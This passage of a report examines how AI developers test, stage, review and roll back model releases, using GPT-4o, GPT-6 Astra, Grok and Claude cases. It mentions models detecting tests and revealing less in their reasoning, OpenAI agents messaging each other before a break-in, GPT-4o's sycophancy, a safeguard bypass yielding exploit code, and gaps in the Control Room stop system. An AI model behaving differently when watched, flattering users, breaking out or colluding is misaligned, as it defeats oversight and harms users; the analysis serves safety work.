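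The advantage may be shrinking. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reduction didn't come only from those tasks. The repeated comparison can't rule out suspicions that the model never wrote down, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

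Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. The model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

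A canary largely avoids this problem because the users are real, which is a good reason to run one even after the other tests look fine, and to apply the same graders before and after release. If the rate in real use is far above the forecast, either the simulation was unrealistic or the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. A canary can reveal this gap before the rollout reaches everyone.

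### Staff first, then selected outsiders

Developers usually let their own employees use a model before customers do. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The company then restricted use for a period before making the model widely available internally as a coding agent. Monitors watched all its tool use and could alert a person to stop it.

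Staff use can reveal faults that tests miss, as OpenAI found with the long-running model it had to pause using internally. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model's persistence was part of the problem, because an agent that works longer has more chances to do something nobody wanted.

But staff are a small and unusual group. If 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day for two weeks, they have 280,000 in total, and tripling the rate of harmful answers would produce about eight cases instead of three. Even that is optimistic, because employees mostly use the model for work and few are teenagers or in a crisis. Internal use is a much better test of coding agents, because staff and customers use them for similar things, provided both use the same build. Anthropic's staff were often on a different build from customers in the spring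 of 2026, when Claude Code was losing its reasoning.

Developers often give the new version to a selected group of outsiders next. OpenAI initially gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend access through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. This limits misuse while the company learns how well its safeguards work. It is less useful for finding ordinary regressions, because security specialists are even less like typical users than staff are.

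These steps take time. OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over the previous several weeks to strengthen its protections.

### Waiting periods and reviews

Some proposals set the length of the delay in advance. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He described this as an experiment.

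A fixed wait protects testing from deadlines, because without one, someone in the company can argue for skipping any day of tests. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes making such a wait a legal requirement. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, so that it couldn't test one version and use another. It could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear.

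How long a test should run depends on the fault. GPT-4o's flattery became obvious within two days, while the routing error in Claude's servers did little visible damage for 24 days. Even a 90-day test can miss a fault if nobody measures the behaviour it affects.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the company's safeguards into three stages (research, use by staff and public release) and requires a review before a model moves from one to the next. Training now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

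The reviews are supposed to draw on *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The main benefit of safety cases for releases may be that developers have to write down their assumptions, which makes weak ones easier to spot. For example, a developer might assume that users will report any fault, but users may not report flattery.

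A review also needs someone who can block the release. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt releases, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

### Setting the pass mark before the test

Medical-device regulation offers a stricter model. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a set of software changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes, the tests for each one and the results the new version must achieve. A new version can go to patients without a new application only if it meets these criteria.

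A developer that sets its release criteria before seeing the results can't simply choose the result it likes best. OpenAI may have been right to let good results with live users outweigh GPT-5.6 Sol's lower self-harm score in August 2026. But if it had stated beforehand how large a fall would block the release, and which test would take priority if the results conflicted, outsiders could judge the decision against those criteria instead of relying on OpenAI's explanation.

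The device rules would be hard to copy in full because they suit limited changes, such as retraining a scanner's software on more images. New weights can change a chatbot's behaviour in many ways, and nobody can set a pass mark for a fault they haven't anticipated. Developers could still set pass marks for known dangers, including self-harm, deception and unauthorised actions.

### Which check would have caught each case

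The last table matches each of the 20 cases counted earlier with the check most likely to have caught it. The delays are rough estimates and assume the developer already has the necessary tools. They are also optimistic, since it's much easier to choose the right test once the fault is known.

Simple controls would probably have stopped six of the cases within hours, including the worst of Grok's text failures. A canary is the most useful check for only two cases and could have helped with two more. In another two, the developer's tests found the problem, but Anthropic went ahead with the lower effort setting anyway.

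Most of these faults could be detected in far fewer than 400,000 conversations, partly because the faults that people notice and report are the blatant ones. A harmful answer whose rate rose from 1 to 3 in 100,000 would probably not appear in the table.

| Case | Check most likely to have caught it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | A sycophancy test, or replayed conversations graded for flattery | A few days |
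| The withdrawn o4-mini update | A canary comparing content flags | Up to a week |
| OpenAI's goblin habit | Word counts in replayed conversations, compared with a fixed older version | About a day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests, which caught it | Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Grok's prompt edits of February and May 2025 (two cases) | Compulsory approval by a second person | Minutes to hours |
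| Grok's antisemitic posts | Comparing the full instructions the model receives before and after the update | Hours |
| Claude's routing error | An automatic check that requests reach the right servers | Almost none |
| Claude's two other server bugs | Exact tests on each type of chip, with a canary as backup | Hours to days |
| Claude Code's lower effort | Anthropic's own tests, which caught it | None, because Anthropic accepted the loss |
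| Claude Code's lost reasoning | A canary comparing cache misses | A few days |
| Claude Code's length limit | A broader evaluation with more runs | Several days |
| GPT-5.2's shortened reasoning | An automatic comparison of settings | Minutes |
| Grok's image editing on X | Misuse tests before launch | Days, plus weeks to build filters |
| Long ChatGPT conversations | Long simulated conversations, and monitoring of whole conversations | Weeks |
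| Break-ins by OpenAI's agents | Live monitoring of every test run | Days to weeks |
| Break-ins by other developers' models | Confirming before each test that the internet connection is closed | Minutes |
| Prompt injection flaws in Gemini | Paid attacks by outside specialists | Weeks |
| Hackers' use of AI to find a flaw | No release test; limited access or account monitoring might help | Weeks to months for limited access |

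## Rolling back, and what prevents it

Some faults will get past every check, and the developer then has to decide whether to return to the earlier version. Rolling back is routine for ordinary software, but for a model it can be slow or impossible, and some users may oppose it.

### What makes software reversible

A rollback is easiest when the old version is still running. Many teams leave it on some servers until they trust the new one, so they can go back just by redirecting requests. This is expensive with a large model, because every copy occupies a group of graphics processors. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers. Keeping the old model ready to take over all the traffic at once would require another 1,000. Keeping it on 100 extra servers would add only 10% to the cost, but engineers would have to load the old weights onto 900 more before the old model could serve everyone.

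The old version must also handle data that the new one wrote. If an updated shopping site stores addresses in a new format, the earlier code may not be able to read orders placed since the update. Engineers avoid this by first releasing code that reads both formats.

A chatbot's data is mostly text, which any model can read, but a conversation may have grown too long for the older model's context window. The faulty model's replies also stay in the user's history, and perhaps in saved memories, where they can influence the older model after the rollback. Developers could label each reply and memory with the model version that wrote it, and remove the faulty version's memories along with its weights.

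### Changes that engineers can and can't separate

Feature flags let engineers undo one change and keep the others. With flags on three changes, they can run any of eight combinations. Much of the system around a model can work this way, including prompts, filters and tools such as web search. The operator has to store every version of the prompt and record which settings each conversation used. Flags can interact. If engineers switch off web search but leave in a prompt that tells the model to search, the model may make up search results.

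Nobody can separate changes to the weights after a single training run has merged them. Training adjusts the same numbers again and again, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it:

final weights = starting weights + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Even if OpenAI had saved every adjustment (each Δ) from the April 2025 GPT-4o update, it couldn't have subtracted the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and kept the effect of fresher data, because without the ratings all the later adjustments would have been different. It would have had to train the model again without the ratings. Instead, it rolled back the whole update, including its better problem-solving in science and maths.

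Developers can keep some changes separate by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to a model or remove. Adapters suit a particular style or skill better than a general improvement, and two that work well alone may work badly together.

### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back

The April rollback met little resistance from users, who had only had the new version for a few days. By August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users at the same time.

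| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches it |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it in ChatGPT |
| Within days | It returns as an option for paying users |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT begins moving some sensitive conversations to other models |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT, except for some business uses |
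| 3 April 2026 | The business uses end |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI plans to shut down the last dated versions for developers |

Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work and other tasks. One person wrote "I lost my digital friend". Another, who used the model in a creative business, complained of losing it without notice. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning".

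The posts in Lai's sample came from 381 accounts, all using a campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how many ChatGPT users felt this way. They are better evidence of what made people angry. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced", the share was 51.6%, though Lai considers this group too small to support a firm conclusion. Language about grief and betrayal was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. Advance notice and a period with both models available might therefore have prevented much of the anger, but probably not the grief.

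OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The company later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). One Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) called GPT-5 "a disaster" but found the world "semi-acceptable again" after switching back. Others couldn't switch back, including a user in Lai's sample who had lost a companion called Solace and whose team account didn't offer GPT-4o.

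The final retirement was more gradual. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, and by then it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could.

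Old conversations remain, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says they now continue with newer models. That may be little comfort to someone attached to GPT-4o's manner. One user Lai quotes, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

### When the older version is the less safe one

By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4o was less safe than GPT-5 in the kind of conversation that creates such attachments. It was more sycophantic and gave bad answers more often in mental health emergencies. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

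Removing GPT-4o therefore hurt people who had come to depend on it, but restoring it exposed some people, perhaps often the same ones, to a model more likely to encourage a delusion. A developer that judges a rollback only by complaints will hear from people who miss the old model, but rarely from people it was harming.

In September 2025 OpenAI tried a compromise by letting ChatGPT switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This kept GPT-4o available for other uses while reducing its most dangerous use. But many of its supporters wanted it for emotional conversations, and Wu found that such changes became part of the dispute.

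Some critics saw the protest itself as a sign of danger. One, whose argument VentureBeat summarises, said that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that it led them to resist its retirement. This is plausible for some of the campaigners, but people also defend tools that have never flattered them. On OpenAI's community forum, developers have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 and two text-to-speech programs, and one developer argued that "familiar voices matter". Users' attachment to a model therefore isn't evidence that it is unsafe, though it can make an unsafe model hard to withdraw.

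Lai suggests planning for a model's end with archives, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry parts of the relationship to a new model. If the old model is less safe, optional access is the riskiest option, because the people most attached to that model are the most likely to use it. An archive lets people keep their conversations without continuing them on the old model.

### Dated snapshots

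Developers who build on OpenAI's models can avoid sudden replacements by using a *snapshot*, a fixed version with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The name chatgpt-4o-latest referred to whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using, so the model could change without the developer doing anything.

An app that stayed on OpenAI's November 2024 snapshot avoided the flattery of April 2025, but it has also missed every later improvement in how OpenAI's models respond to people in crisis. Any fault in the snapshot's weights is permanent, although a developer can add filters or new instructions to work around it. A snapshot would not have prevented the server bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, because those bugs didn't alter the weights.

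Snapshots eventually end too. OpenAI will shut down its last two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. A developer who has stayed on the November 2024 version will then have to accept almost 26 months of changes at once. This could cause several problems together that smaller updates might have caused one at a time, and the developer won't be able to return to the old version. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on both models first and compare answers, speed and cost. Developers whose apps deal with vulnerable people should also compare how the models respond to dangerous requests.

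OpenAI announced the shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. GPT-5's snapshot got six months. The policy allows less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of retirements gives no such reason for GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. Businesses and universities that use ChatGPT itself can turn on some older models, but only for a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

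Snapshots also help outsiders test whether updates cause failures, by letting them give the same conversation to an old and a new version. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to turn that month's improved GPT-4o into a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it never did. OpenAI evidently restored this March version in April. It removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, so outsiders can no longer check how sycophantic the restored version was.

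### What a rollback can't undo

If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them. If it later finds a serious fault, it can only take down its own copy, release a better version and warn people to switch. Anyone who already has the files can keep using them, pass them on, remove the filters around the model, or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

The same permanence protects users from losing a model they depend on. In one thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. Published weights would also have let researchers test every version of GPT-4o. But a developer needs much more confidence to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities than to offer the model on its own servers, where it can still withdraw it.

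Going back to an older model doesn't reverse harm already done, either. It can't recover a deleted inbox or make copied data private again. A model's public output can also outlast the fault that produced it, as Grok's "MechaHitler" posts did.

An older model may also be more vulnerable to attacks discovered since its release. In OpenAI's tests, malicious instructions in outside material worked about 18 times as often against GPT-6 Astra's predecessor as against Astra (3.77 / 0.21 ≈ 18). Reverting to the predecessor because of an unrelated fault would have brought that weakness back. The developer can put newer filters around the old weights, but it may never have tested that combination.

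### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

When no earlier version is safe enough, the remaining option is to stop the model. OpenAI built Control Room for this, a system that tracks the jobs running in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

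1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission and refuses.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores permissions instead of rechecking each one. OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate.

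If 1,000 agents each issue one command a second, they can issue 35,000 more in the 35 seconds before they stop, and a program that an agent has already started on another computer may keep running after that. The 35 seconds begin only once a person or a monitor triggers the stop, and noticing the problem usually takes far longer. OpenAI's agents left each other messages for about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

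Control Room also stops output if it fails or if anyone tampers with it. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. In a public chatbot, the same rule could cut off hundreds of millions of people because of a fault in the safety system. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services have separate ways to take a model offline.

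### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had to take its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026, three days after releasing them. They share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while only selected partners could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even on US soil. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

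Customers still had Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, which had been its most capable generally available model until that week. Few could have built much on Fable in three days, so its withdrawal was much less disruptive than the loss of GPT-4o after 451 days. In *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Willing (2026) still called the withdrawal a warning for businesses that rely on such models. A business can prepare by testing its product on a second model, preferably from another company, since the next order might cover all of one developer's models.

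The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, returning users to older models did not remove this ability. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government gave few details. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

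Some US organisations regained access to Mythos after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic kept the same model but trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, so the restored product is less useful to some programmers.

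If Anthropic's tests are right, the older models could do the same thing, and the more powerful release mainly brought new scrutiny. The date alone makes this look like a failure caused by new weights.
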